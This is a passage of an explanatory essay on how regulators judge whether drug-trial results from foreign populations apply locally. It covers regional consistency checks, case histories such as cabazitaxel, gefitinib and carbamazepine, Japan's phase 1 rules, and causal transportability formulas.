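Method 1 also can't be applied by every country in the same trial, because five countries that each required 22% of the patients would together require 110%. Method 2 is less demanding, since it requires only an 80% chance that the drug appears better than placebo in every region. For a trial in three regions with 90% power, MHLW puts the necessary Japanese share at about 15%.

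The United States now has a version of this problem too. *Consistency Assessment of Regional Treatment Effect for Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (Qing, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 draft in which the FDA worries that the falling share of Americans in cancer trials makes it harder to tell whether a drug works as well for Americans as for patients elsewhere.

### Small regions often disagree by chance

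Suppose a region has 10% of the patients in a trial with 90% power, and the drug works equally well everywhere. If *s* is the standard error of the overall result, the standard error of the regional result is *s*/√0.1 = 3.16*s*, almost as large as the true effect of 3.24*s*. The observed effect in that region will therefore fall below zero about 15% of the time, making the drug look harmful there. Among trials with a significant overall result, this happens about 14% of the time.

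| Region's share of patients | Chance of showing at least half the overall effect | Chance of a reversed effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 23% |
| 10% | 70% | 15% |
| 22% | 80% | 6% |
| 40% | 89% | 2% |

The more regions a trial has, the more likely it is that at least one will show a reversed effect. With ten regions that each have 10% of the patients, the chance is about 81%. Qing and colleagues' 2024 paper considers successful trials planned with 80% power at a one-sided 5% level. With two equal regions, the results favour the drug in both 98% of the time, but with four, they favour it in all of them only 77% of the time. A developer who compares two versions of a chatbot in ten languages, with few prompts in each, should expect similar reversals. The developer has less excuse for small samples, though, because adding prompts costs much less than enrolling patients.

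Statisticians can use an interaction test to check whether a regional difference is larger than chance would explain. ICH warns that such tests often have very low power. If a drug had no effect in a region with 10% of the patients, the test would detect the difference from the other regions only about 16% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the drug works as well in a small region as elsewhere.

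Reversals do turn up in practice. Watanabe, Sugiyama and Kondo (2026), in *Impact of Japanese Subpopulation Data and Overall Survival in Pivotal Trials*, reviewed 165 approvals of cancer drugs in Japan between April 2020 and March 2025. In 13 of them (7.9%), Japanese patients had a hazard ratio above 1 (worse on the new treatment) on a main endpoint. Five of the 13 give an idea of the numbers:

| Treatment and cancer | Japanese patients (share of trial) | Overall hazard ratio | Japanese hazard ratio (95% interval) |
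|---|---|---|---|
| Isatuximab, multiple myeloma | 13 (4.2%) | 0.60 | 1.2 (0.13 to 11.8) |
| Nivolumab and cabozantinib, kidney | 46 (7.1%) | 0.51 | 1.68 (0.54 to 5.21) |
| Atezolizumab and bevacizumab, liver | 61 (12.3%) | 0.58 | 1.71 (0.50 to 5.84) |
| Abemaciclib, breast | 377 (6.7%) | 0.75 | 1.28 (0.57 to 2.89) |
| Pembrolizumab, bile duct | 102 (9.5%) | 0.83 | 1.08 (0.70 to 1.68) |

Apart from one stomach cancer trial in which more than half the patients were Japanese, the Japanese share was between 3 and 13%. All 13 confidence intervals for Japanese patients include 1, and 11 also include the overall hazard ratio. The other two, in kidney and endometrial cancer, narrowly exclude it. This looks much more like chance than like 13 drugs that harm Japanese patients. In one leukaemia trial, the Japanese hazard ratio for death fell from 1.17 to 0.93 after six more months of follow-up.

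Japan's regulator, the PMDA, reasoned similarly. Its reviewers pointed to the small numbers of Japanese patients and events, and relied on the overall result and on evidence from the drugs' other approved uses. Watanabe and colleagues found no hazard ratio at which the regulator became stricter, and only one of the 13 cases led to a Japanese label that shows the Japanese results. The PMDA's judgement was probably right in most of these cases. But 13 Japanese patients were also too few to reveal a real problem with isatuximab, so its approval depended almost entirely on foreign patients and on the belief that Japanese patients are similar.

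The 7.9% figure understates how often Japanese results reverse, because the 165 approvals include some based on trials without a control group, which can't produce a hazard ratio. If only 100 had a Japanese hazard ratio, for example, the rate would be 13%. The review also leaves out drugs that the PMDA rejected or that companies withdrew, and these may have had worse Japanese results. All three authors work for Gilead Sciences, which sells cancer drugs and benefits when regulators are flexible about local data. Anyone can check their counts against public reports, but their praise for the regulator's pragmatism deserves some caution.

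### Three explanations for a regional difference

A difference between regions may come from chance, from an effect modifier that is more common in one region, or from a badly run trial. If the cause is chance, the overall result is the best guide for the region. If it is an effect modifier, the regulator may need to restrict who gets the drug or how doctors use it. If investigators ran the trial badly in one region, that region's results may be poor evidence about the drug anywhere.

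Under E17, investigators trying to explain a regional difference should begin with factors they named before the trial, then examine factors known to predict how patients fare, and only then search more widely. They should give more weight to an explanation if it makes biological sense and the same pattern appears in other endpoints or other trials. The order matters because an analyst who tries enough characteristics will nearly always find one that seems to explain the difference.

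The well-known PLATO trial compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel, an older drug that also prevents clots, in patients with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies). Qing and colleagues recount that ticagrelor was better overall, but that the hazard ratio in North America favoured clopidogrel. The investigators had planned the regional comparison in advance. North American patients had taken higher doses of aspirin, which may explain the difference. But the FDA took considerably longer to approve the drug because the investigators found this explanation only after seeing the results.

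Aspirin is a plausible effect modifier because it acts on the same blood cells as ticagrelor. Its dose depends on doctors' habits, which makes it a good example of an extrinsic factor. But the investigators didn't assign aspirin doses at random, so patients on high doses may have differed in other ways. High doses were also largely an American habit, which makes it hard to separate the effect of aspirin from that of anything else about American care. Chance remains a serious possibility. When the FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011, it required a warning against taking more than 100 mg of aspirin a day with it. The warning was sensible given this uncertainty, because it protects patients if aspirin was the cause and does them little harm if the cause was chance.

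China did restrict the use of luspatercept, Qing and colleagues' other example. The drug treats anaemia in people with beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. In the BELIEVE trial, it worked better in patients who had needed fewer transfusions beforehand. China approved it only for patients who need regular transfusions but no more than 15 units of red blood cells in 24 weeks.

For cases like this, Qing and colleagues propose a second step when a region fails a criterion such as Method 1. The analyst tests whether similar patients respond differently in that region than elsewhere. If they don't seem to, the analyst reweights the region's patients to match the mix in the other regions and applies the criterion again. The earlier blood-pressure drug produced a fall of 12 points in patients under 65 and 4 points in older ones. If only a tenth of a region's patients are under 65, their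 average fall is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.8 points, less than half the 10 points seen elsewhere. After reweighting, the region's result is also 10 points, and it passes.

This procedure has two problems. The test for different responses is an interaction test, so it will often miss a real difference in a small region. Also, a region that passes after reweighting still has mostly older patients, whose average fall of about 4.8 points may not be worth the side effects.

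TOPCAT shows how trial conduct can produce a regional difference. It compared spironolactone with placebo in people with a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps normally but fills poorly. There was no clear benefit overall, but patients in the Americas seemed to benefit, whereas those in Russia and Georgia did not. Patients on placebo in Russia and Georgia had far fewer deaths and hospital stays than those in the Americas, which raised doubts about whether many of them had the disease. Investigators later tested stored blood for a substance the body makes from spironolactone and found none in many Russian patients who had reported taking the drug.

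Missed tablets alone would probably not hide the whole effect. Suppose spironolactone reduces the number of patients with a serious event from 20 in 100 to 16 in 100, but 30% of the patients assigned to it never take it. The treated group would then have 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 20 = 17.2 events per 100, and the drug would seem to prevent 14% of events instead of 20%. Enrolling people who don't have the disease would reduce the apparent benefit further, because the drug has nothing to treat in them.

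The blood tests are better evidence than a search through patient characteristics, because they check directly whether patients received the treatment. Even so, discarding Russia and Georgia and declaring the drug a success would be a mistake, because the trial as a whole missed its goal and people emphasised the American subgroup after seeing the data. A company that examines only the sites with bad results can usually find fault with them, so investigators should test blood in every region, preferably before anyone knows the results. ICH also recommends central monitoring during a trial, so that investigators notice regional differences in follow-up or tablet-taking while they can still correct them.

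### Borrowing strength from other regions

Regulators who use the overall result to interpret data from a small region are informally combining two sources of evidence, which Bayesian methods do explicitly. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what effects are plausible in the region given the results elsewhere, and updates it with the local data. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. The local estimate moves towards the overall one, and its interval becomes narrower.

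How far it moves depends mainly on how much the analyst thinks true effects vary between regions. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points elsewhere, and a small local study finds a fall of 2 points with a standard error of 4. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects across regions. In the simplest model, the local result gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + 4²)

and the result from elsewhere gets the rest. If τ is 2, the local weight is 0.2 and the combined estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 12. If τ is 8, the local weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.6 points, with an interval from about −3 to 11. The same data would lead to approval under one assumption and probably to another study under the other. A trial in three or four regions contains very little information about τ, so the analyst's choice often matters more than the local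 patients do.

The model also assumes that the regions are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. This is a strong assumption if reviewers already know that local patients break the drug down slowly. *Bridging across patient subgroups in phase I oncology trials* (Zheng, Hampson and Jaki, 2021), a paper on early trials to find a safe dose, relaxes it by giving some prior probability to a group being unlike all the others. If that group's results look very different, the outside data have little influence on its estimate.

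In the blood-pressure example, suppose the analyst gives an 80% probability to the borrowing model (τ = 2) and 20% to a standalone model in which the local effect could be almost anything (centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10). The borrowing model's probability falls to 66% after a local result of 2 points, and to 2% after a result of −6. Borrowing therefore stops when the regions clearly conflict, but mostly continues when the conflict is moderate and harder to distinguish from chance. Zheng and colleagues say that the analyst must set the initial probabilities before the trial, with advice from pharmacologists.

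Another approach is to give each foreign patient less weight than a local one. At a weight of 0.1, for example, 1,000 foreign patients count as 100. *Estimating Similarity of Dose–Response Relationships in Phase I Clinical Trials* (Ollier, Zohar and colleagues, 2021) builds on earlier work that set such weights by measuring how similar the two sets of results are. It compares how side effects increase with dose in Japanese and Caucasian patients, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. Among six cancer drugs, the distance was about 0.3 for edotecarin and above 0.8 for eribulin, so foreign data should get much more weight for edotecarin. Ollier and colleagues also cite a comparison of the highest tolerable doses of 21 targeted cancer drugs. The Japanese dose was lower for two drugs and the same for ten, and the doses tested for the other nine could not be compared.

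Borrowing data from other regions can defeat the purpose of a consistency check. *Consistency assessment and regional sample size calculation for MRCTs* (2025) applies Method 1 to regional estimates that borrowing has already moved towards the overall result, most of all in the regions with the fewest patients. In the blood-pressure example, the local fall of 2 points fails the test because it is less than half the overall effect, but the combined estimate of 8.4 passes easily, mostly because of patients in other countries. ICH permits such estimates when a region is small, and wants companies to show how the answer changes under different assumptions. A regulator should also ask to see the local result before any borrowing.

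## What happened when regulators relied on foreign data

Bridging studies are worth doing only if drugs sometimes behave differently in different populations, the studies reveal the difference, and someone acts on it. The record since 1998 is mixed on all three. Large differences are uncommon for most drugs, but in some of the worst cases regulators had the local evidence before approval and made little use of it.

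### How often drugs behave differently

*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Drug Disposition and Response* (Ramamoorthy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 21% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013 had blood levels or effects that differed by race, by ethnicity, or by gene variants that are more common in some populations than in others. The share was about 10% for drugs approved between 2014 and 2019. Both shares are higher than the 6.5% in the review of 620 drug labels, partly because they include genetic differences. A drug can be counted because some people break it down slowly, even if nobody has compared Asian and European patients.

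Many of these differences are small. Ramamoorthy (2023), in slides on how the FDA reviews such evidence titled *Clinical Pharmacology Considerations for Evaluating Race, Ethnicity, Geography, and Ancestry*, counts any change of more than 20% in blood levels as a difference. Skerritt and colleagues argue that a change of 20 to 40% rarely requires a new dose unless the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is narrow. They add that fewer drugs with such a narrow gap have reached late-stage trials in recent years, and that more new medicines are antibodies. Both trends could explain why the share fell by half, but it could also have fallen because companies looked less hard for differences. Ramamoorthy and colleagues warn that trials with too few patients from some groups leave the risks and benefits for those groups uncertain.

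Differences in approved doses are even weaker evidence of biological differences. Skerritt and colleagues cite a comparison of Japan and South Korea, whose populations have very similar drug-processing genes. Yet more than 40% of the small-molecule drugs (mostly tablets) approved between 2012 and 2020 had different dosing in the two countries, compared with just over 10% of antibodies. Genes can't explain most of these dosing differences, which probably owe more to local trial designs, cautious regulators and companies' commercial choices.

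*Differences in Approved Doses and Drug Lag* (Koyama, Abe and colleagues, 2025) compared 579 drugs approved in Japan between 2012 and 2021 with their American versions. When companies had used multinational trials, doses differed less between the two countries and Japanese approval came sooner after American approval. Some of this is almost automatic, because a trial that gives everyone the same dose can hardly support two different ones. Companies are also more likely to choose a joint trial when they expect patients to respond alike. So the finding doesn't show that the shared dose is best for Japanese patients.

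### Side effects of cancer drugs in Japan

Safety is a harder test of foreign data than dose. In *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs* (2022), Uzu, Sato and colleagues, most of whom worked for Japan's regulator, the PMDA, examined its review reports on 44 cancer drugs approved between 2010 and 2020. They looked for side effects affecting the bone marrow, liver, kidneys and lungs. They counted a drug as riskier in Japanese patients if the rate of a side effect was at least 10 percentage points higher than in other patients. The threshold was 5 points for interstitial lung disease, which inflames and scars the lungs and can be fatal.

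By this standard, 32 of the 44 drugs (73%) were riskier in Japanese patients, which is surely an overestimate. Suppose a side effect affects 30% of patients everywhere, and a drug's trials include 30 Japanese patients and 300 others. The Japanese rate will be at least 10 points higher by chance about one time in eight. Uzu and colleagues took the largest difference in each category, and with five independent side effects to choose from, at least one would pass the threshold by chance about half the time. They did not count the drugs that looked safer in Japanese patients, though that count would have shown how much of the pattern was chance.

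Some of the differences are too large for that explanation, though:

| Drug | Side effect | Japanese patients | Other patients | Japanese rate on the Japanese label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabazitaxel | Fever with low white cells | 24 of 44 (55%) | 28 of 371 (8%) | No |
| Eribulin | Low white cells | 80 of 81 (99%) | 481 of 827 (58%) | Yes |
| Trastuzumab deruxtecan | Interstitial lung disease | 51 of 316 (16%) | 21 of 329 (6%) | No |
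| Necitumumab | Low white cell count | 53 of 90 (59%) | 8 of 538 (1.5%) | No |
| Crizotinib | Low white cells | 3 of 15 (20%) | 3 of 104 (3%) | Yes |

Doctors can record the same blood result as "neutropenia" or as "neutrophil count decreased", so different recording habits between countries could produce much of the gap in the necitumumab figures.

A small study of blood levels in Japanese volunteers, the cheapest kind of local evidence, would have missed most of these differences in risk. Of the 25 riskier drugs for which the PMDA had compared blood levels, 20 showed no difference, three had higher levels in Japanese patients and two had lower ones. Body weight doesn't explain the pattern. If smaller patients were getting too much drug, the problem should have been worst among drugs given at one fixed dose, but 19 of 29 such drugs were riskier in Japanese patients, compared with eight of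 the ten that doctors adjust for body size.

Larger local studies did reveal some of them, but only seven of the 32 Japanese labels gave the higher Japanese rate. The labels followed no consistent rule about when to include it. The crizotinib label gave a rate based on 15 Japanese patients, while the trastuzumab deruxtecan label left out one based on 316.

Cabazitaxel, a drug for prostate cancer, shows how relying on foreign data can harm patients. In an early trial, 24 of 44 Japanese patients developed a fever with a low white blood cell count, which leaves the body open to infection. The rate in the foreign trial was 7.5%. The PMDA's reviewers noticed the high Japanese rate and noted that the sample was small, but even the 95% interval, about 39 to 70%, is far above the foreign rate. The label warned about bone marrow damage but gave only the foreign rate. In the first three months after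 the drug's launch in September 2014, doctors reported 28 severe cases, and five of these patients died. Uzu and colleagues point out that medical guidelines call for preventive treatment when the risk is above 20%, so a doctor who knew the Japanese rate would have had a reason to give it.

The same thing happened with abemaciclib, a breast cancer drug. Five of the Japanese patients (13.2%) in its main trial had interstitial lung disease or a similar condition, but the label gave only the rate across all countries, 2.7%. Within about six months of the launch in November 2018, doctors had reported 14 serious cases and three deaths. The PMDA then issued an urgent warning.

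In both cases local data had shown the risk, but the regulator and the company then averaged it away or left it out. These were the only two of the 44 drugs whose labels had to change within six months because of the side effects studied. None of the 12 drugs with similar rates needed such a change, but with only two label changes, that comparison is weak evidence that Japanese trial rates predict them.

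### Gefitinib: a risk and a benefit that followed different causes

In July 2002, Japan became the first country to approve gefitinib, a tablet for lung cancer. By October, doctors had reported so many cases of interstitial lung disease that the authorities issued an emergency warning. Kudoh and colleagues (2008) followed 3,166 Japanese lung cancer patients to measure the risk. Within 12 weeks, 4.0% of patients on gefitinib developed the disease, compared with 2.1% of those on chemotherapy. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds were about three times as high on gefitinib. Nearly a third of the gefitinib cases were fatal. Among about 23,000 Americans who received the drug before its approval there, the reported rate of the disease was 0.3%.

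The main trial behind Japan's approval had 210 patients, 102 of them Japanese. If 4% of patients develop the disease and a third of those die, the chance that none of 102 patients dies of it is about 25%. Investigators would probably have seen some non-fatal cases, but lung cancer and chemotherapy cause similar problems, and without an untreated group, they could not tell how many cases gefitinib had caused.

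No one has found a gene that accounts for the Japanese excess. Doctors who know about the risk and have easy access to CT scanners will also diagnose more cases, and Japan has more scanners per person than almost any other country. The true difference between countries may be smaller than the reported one. Warning Japanese doctors was still right, because more careful diagnosis is a much weaker explanation for deaths.

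Tumour mutations explained why gefitinib's benefit also seemed to depend on ethnicity. In an international trial of 1,692 patients, the drug did not significantly prolong survival overall, but Asian patients appeared to live longer on it. Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a protein that signals cells to grow, and works best in tumours with certain EGFR mutations. These mutations are several times as common in lung cancer patients in East Asia as in Europe.

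The IPASS trial separated the two explanations. It compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 patients in East Asia, nearly all of whom had never smoked. Gefitinib was much better than chemotherapy for patients whose tumours had a mutation (the hazard ratio for the cancer growing or the patient dying was 0.48) and much worse for those without one (2.85). About 40% of the patients with a usable test result had no mutation, so prescribing gefitinib to patients because they were East Asian would have given many of them the wrong treatment. In 2015 the FDA approved gefitinib for patients whose tumours have the mutations, whatever their ancestry.

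### Carbamazepine: when the cause can be measured

The history of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, shows what a regulator can do once the cause of a population difference is known, although it doesn't test the E5 procedure because doctors were using the drug long before ICH existed. HLA-B proteins display fragments of a cell's contents to the immune system. Carbamazepine can attach to the version made by people with the HLA-B\*1502 variant, and immune cells then attack the skin as if it were infected. In severe cases the skin comes away in sheets, and many of these patients die.

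Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 4,877 patients in Taiwan who were about to start carbamazepine. The 7.7% who carried the variant got another drug or kept their old one. The past rate of 0.23% implied about ten severe skin reactions in the whole group, but there were none.

A bridging study could easily have missed this danger. At a rate of 0.23%, a study of 300 patients has about a 50% chance of including even one case. The gene test is far more informative, but also imprecise. If almost all the reactions occur in carriers, only about 3% of carriers (0.23 divided by 7.7) would have one, so for each patient the test protects, roughly 30 others go without a drug they could have taken safely.

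The FDA advises doctors to test patients whose ancestry puts them at risk, which in practice mostly means Asian ancestry. This is a crude criterion, because doctors would find one carrier for every 13 patients tested in Taiwan but fewer than one for every 100 in Japan. Japanese patients also have reactions linked to a different variant, HLA-A\*3101, which the test for HLA-B\*1502 does not detect. For abacavir, an HIV drug that causes a dangerous reaction in people with HLA-B\*5701, doctors test everyone regardless of ancestry, which is probably the better policy wherever a test is cheap enough.

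### Sintilimab: why the FDA refused data from China

The American company Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent applied for US approval of sintilimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Their main trial, ORIENT-11, had 397 patients with advanced lung cancer, all in China. Patients who received sintilimab with chemotherapy went a median of 8.9 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.0 months for chemotherapy alone (hazard ratio 0.48). In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run more trials before approval, and the FDA rejected the application the following month.

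American law allows approval on foreign data alone if the data apply to American patients and medical practice, competent investigators ran the trials, and the FDA can inspect the sites if it needs to. The FDA objected that ORIENT-11, the trial of sintilimab, took patients from only one country and so did not reflect the diversity of American patients. Its stronger objection was that the trial compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone. When the trial began in 2018, American doctors were already giving similar patients chemotherapy with pembrolizumab, another antibody of the same type, and that combination had roughly halved the risk of death in its own trial. ORIENT-11 could show that sintilimab was better than chemotherapy alone, but not that it was as good as the treatment Americans were getting. It was also not designed to show whether patients lived longer.

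Sintilimab failed mainly at the first question in the E5 flowchart, whether the evidence meets local standards, and a bridging study of its effects in Americans would not have fixed this. The FDA reasonably asked instead for a multi-regional trial against current treatment, with survival as the main outcome. The argument that the drug might work differently in Americans for biological reasons was weak, because closely related antibodies work in patients around the world. Critics of the decision were right to separate that argument from the question of evidence standards.

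The FDA treated toripalimab, a similar antibody, differently. It approved the drug in October 2023 for a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States, based largely on a trial of 289 patients in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore. An American trial would have been slow to recruit, and toripalimab did not have to match an already approved drug for the disease. So trials run entirely in Asia could be enough for approval when they used a relevant comparison treatment and the need for the drug was great.

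### Is nationality a useful stand-in?

Skerritt and colleagues conclude that regulators rarely have scientific grounds for requiring trials to include patients from a particular country. They propose making multi-regional trials the default and asking for local studies only if early research or evidence from related drugs suggests a difference. Two of the three authors work for Eli Lilly, which makes abemaciclib and applied to sell sintilimab. The company would save money under such a rule, though the argument should still be judged on its evidence.

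Regulators' best evidence concerns genes. A variant called CYP2D6\*10, which slows the breakdown of several drugs, makes up about 42% of the copies of the CYP2D6 gene in Asian populations and 3 to 7% elsewhere. Everyone has two copies of the gene. If people inherit them independently, about 18% of Asian patients have two slow copies (0.42²), 49% have one and 34% have none (0.58²). At a frequency of 5%, only one person in 400 has two. Regulators can therefore learn a lot from ancestry about how common slow breakdown will be in a population, but doctors can learn little from it about an individual patient, since about a third of Asian patients don't carry the variant.

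Unlike a doctor, a regulator has to decide before approval whether a country's patients are likely to have a problem that nobody has yet explained. Nationality is most useful at this stage because it captures the combined effects of genes, diagnosis, other medicines and hospital habits, including causes no one has thought to measure. Skerritt and colleagues accept that national differences in medical practice and trial design can change results. Once investigators know the cause, as with EGFR or HLA-B\*1502, they should measure it instead of relying on nationality, but they still can't do this for interstitial lung disease.

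The case against routine local trials is strongest for efficacy. In the review of 620 drugs, only 0.6% of labels reported an ethnic difference in efficacy. If that were the true rate, repeating efficacy trials for every drug would make sense only if a wrong decision did about 170 times as much harm as repeating the trial. Labels miss some differences, but they would have to miss many to change the conclusion. The case is weaker for toxic cancer drugs, where differences in side effects seem much more common and a few dozen Japanese patients were enough to reveal the danger of cabazitaxel.

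Regulators also want local data for reasons other than biology. The PMDA says its basic principle is to judge a drug in Japanese patients and in the Japanese medical environment. Skerritt and colleagues suspect that some countries require local trials partly to attract research, and Japan's health ministry cites the country's "capabilities in drug discovery and development" as a reason to join trials early. Attracting research may be good industrial policy, but it has no bearing on whether foreign results apply.

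A regulator can also approve a drug and collect the missing evidence afterwards. When the FDA approved belimumab for lupus in 2011, it required a randomised trial in African American patients, according to Ramamoorthy. Japan often makes companies monitor every patient who takes a new drug until enough data have accumulated. This monitoring helped confirm the danger of cabazitaxel, though only after patients had died. Monitoring makes most sense when no affordable trial could detect a risk, and it is a poor reason to ignore a risk already found in a trial.

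### Drug lag and Japan's relaxation of 2023

Local requirements can also keep drugs away from patients. Kobayashi and Narukawa (2024), in *New Drug Development Strategy in Japan*, describe a newer problem called drug loss, in which companies never begin developing a drug for Japan. Of 265 new drugs approved in the United States or Europe between 2010 and 2020, companies had begun developing only 31% in Japan by the end of 2020. Many new drugs now come from small foreign companies with no Japanese office, and the need for Japanese data may deter them. The PMDA acknowledges that companies have abandoned some drugs because regulators required additional Japanese trials. But small companies may also stay away because of Japanese drug prices or the cost of setting up there, so these figures don't show how many more drugs would reach Japan if regulators relaxed the data requirements.

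Multi-regional trials might help drugs get approved in Japan, but the evidence for children's cancer drugs is limited. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* examined 62 drug uses that the FDA had approved for children. Japan had also approved 53% of those with multi-regional trials and 31% of the others. With so few uses, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Kobayashi, who works for Pfizer's Japanese research arm, and Narukawa also looked at the data Japan accepted. Almost all of the 159 new drugs approved between April 2019 and March 2024 had some Japanese data on blood levels, efficacy and safety. But about 40% had no Japanese data on how the effect changed with the dose, and 35% had no Japanese results from a large randomised trial. Japan was more flexible about antibodies and similar products, cancer drugs, and drugs for rare diseases. The flexibility about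 antibodies fits the evidence on population differences well, but for cancer drugs it reflects the urgency of treatment more than confidence that side effects will be the same.

In December 2023 Japan relaxed a further requirement, the small safety study in Japanese volunteers (a phase 1 study) that normally came before Japan joined a global trial. Small foreign companies often considered including Japan too late to run one. Under the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Basic principles for conducting phase 1 studies in Japanese* (2023), companies in principle no longer need this study if existing data show that the risk to Japanese participants is acceptable and manageable. For rare, serious or childhood diseases with few treatments, Japanese patients can join if they give properly informed consent. The ministry asks for more caution with drugs, such as cancer drugs, that often cause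 serious harm and have a narrow safety margin.

The change mostly postpones the collection of Japanese data. Companies previously had to compare blood levels of a drug between ethnic groups before a large confirmatory trial, unless they had already done so under a single protocol. They can now do it during the trial, as long as the results are ready when they apply for approval. Japanese patients may therefore enter a large trial before anyone knows whether the dose gives them unusually high levels. For most drugs, earlier access seems worth this risk because such differences rarely matter.

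In JPMA, PhRMA and EFPIA's *Survey Results on the Notification of Conducting Phase I Study in Japanese* (2025), 64 drug companies reported 17 projects in which they had asked the PMDA to let them skip a Japanese phase 1 study or run it later. The PMDA agreed in 13 cases (76%), up from 13 of 22 (59%) in the earlier survey by Hirano and colleagues, but the numbers are too small to show that it has become more lenient. In two of the 13 projects, both for cancer drugs, the company still had to run the Japanese study alongside the global trial. The industry group could not identify what distinguished the accepted arguments from the rejected ones, and several companies asked for worked examples.

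Some foreign companies have taken the new rule to be more lenient than it is. Takai, who runs the Japanese trials contractor EPS, reported alongside the survey that many American and European biotechnology firms had noticed that a Japanese phase 1 study was no longer mandatory but had missed that they still had to consider ethnic differences. One American company was planning to go straight to later trials without a Japanese group, relying on an overseas study that had included a small number of Japanese people.

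## The mathematics of carrying a result to a new population

Regulators mostly rely on judgement to decide whether foreign results apply to local patients. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when a calculation can give the answer. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that earlier writers mostly listed what might go wrong when somebody applies a result elsewhere, and rarely stated the assumptions under which nothing would. E5's lists of intrinsic and extrinsic factors have the same limitation, because they help regulators think of possible differences but not work out which ones would leave the foreign result usable.

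Pearl and Bareinboim call a result transportable if the source trial, observational data from both populations and a set of stated assumptions together determine its value in the target population.

### Causal graphs and selection diagrams

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct effects as arrows. An arrow from age to stroke means age may directly affect the risk of stroke. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out a direct effect. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that determines its value from the variables whose arrows point to it and from influences outside the graph.

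The do-operator distinguishes being assigned a treatment from merely taking it. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and 20% of those who take it die, compared with 10% of the rest. The 20% is P(death | drug), the risk among people who take the drug. P(death | do(drug)) is the risk if everyone in the population took it, which could well be below 10%. In the graph, do(drug) removes every arrow into the treatment and fixes its value. Investigators do the same in practice when they randomise patients, so a trial estimates P(y | do(x)), where *x* is the treatment and *y* the outcome. A regulator wants to know P\*(y | do(x)), where the asterisk marks the target population.

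A selection diagram is one causal graph for both populations, with an extra square node pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. An analyst can mark a variable this way on suspicion alone, but leaving it unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both populations. A mark on age means that the populations may differ in age, not that a 70-year-old may respond differently in each. A mark on the outcome means that people with the same treatment and the same recorded characteristics may still fare differently in the two populations. If every variable is marked, the source trial is of no use. A mark on the treatment alone is harmless, because it means only that doctors in the two places prescribe to different people, and randomisation removes that difference.

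### Reweighting by measured characteristics

Suppose the populations differ only in age, *z*, and investigators have recorded it. The target result is then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where Σz means adding up over the age groups. The derivation has three steps:

1. Split the target population by age, which gives Σz P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x)).
2. Replace P\*(y | do(x), z) with P(y | do(x), z), because the outcome has no mark and its risk within each age group is therefore the same in both populations.
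3. Replace P\*(z | do(x)) with P\*(z), because a treatment can't change anyone's age.

The first term in the formula comes from the source trial, which must include enough patients in every age group. The second term is the age distribution of the target population, which can come from a census or hospital records, so no one there has to take the drug.

Here is an invented drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack:

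| Patients | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Reduction | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 6% | 4% | 2 points | 80% | 40% |
| Older | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 20% | 60% |

The drug reduces average risk by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points in the source population and by 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points in the target population. Forecasts of how often an AI model will fail can use the same formula, with kinds of conversation in place of age groups.

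Now suppose that the 10-point reduction in older patients is itself an average. Half of the older patients in the source population have an active form of an enzyme and get an 18-point reduction, while the other half have a slow form and get a 2-point reduction. Nobody has measured the enzyme. In the target population, only a quarter of older patients have the active form, so the average reduction among older patients there is 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 2 = 6 points. The true benefit in the target population is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 points.

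The formula still gives 6.8, and a larger trial would only make that wrong answer more precise. The unadjusted source result of 3.6 is closer to the truth, so adjusting for some of the differences between populations can be worse than adjusting for none. If investigators had measured the enzyme in both populations, they could have treated each combination of age and enzyme as a separate group, and the formula would have given 4.4.

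Reweighting can also fail when the recorded variable is only a proxy. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, investigators in Los Angeles record language skills but not age, the variable that changes the effect. Language scores differ in New York. If the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers learn language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language would make it wrong. If the scores differ because the ages differ, the result needs correcting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know why the scores differ. Race is often such a proxy in drug trials. For example, a result for "Asian" patients in Japan is a poor guide to carbamazepine's risks in Taiwan.

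### When the variable lies between treatment and outcome

Blood pressure after a month on a drug needs a different formula from age, because the drug itself changes it. If *z* is an intermediate variable of this kind, Pearl and Bareinboim's formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

It holds under these conditions:

- the populations differ only in how the intermediate variable responds to the treatment;
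- in the target population, no hidden factor affects both who gets the treatment and the intermediate variable;
- no hidden factor affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome.

The formula also allows for the drug affecting the outcome by routes other than *z*, because its first term depends on the treatment as well as on *z*. The second condition lets the analyst use ordinary observations of treated people in the target population. If investigators run a small randomised study there instead, they can drop this condition and replace P\*(z | x) with P\*(z | do(x)).

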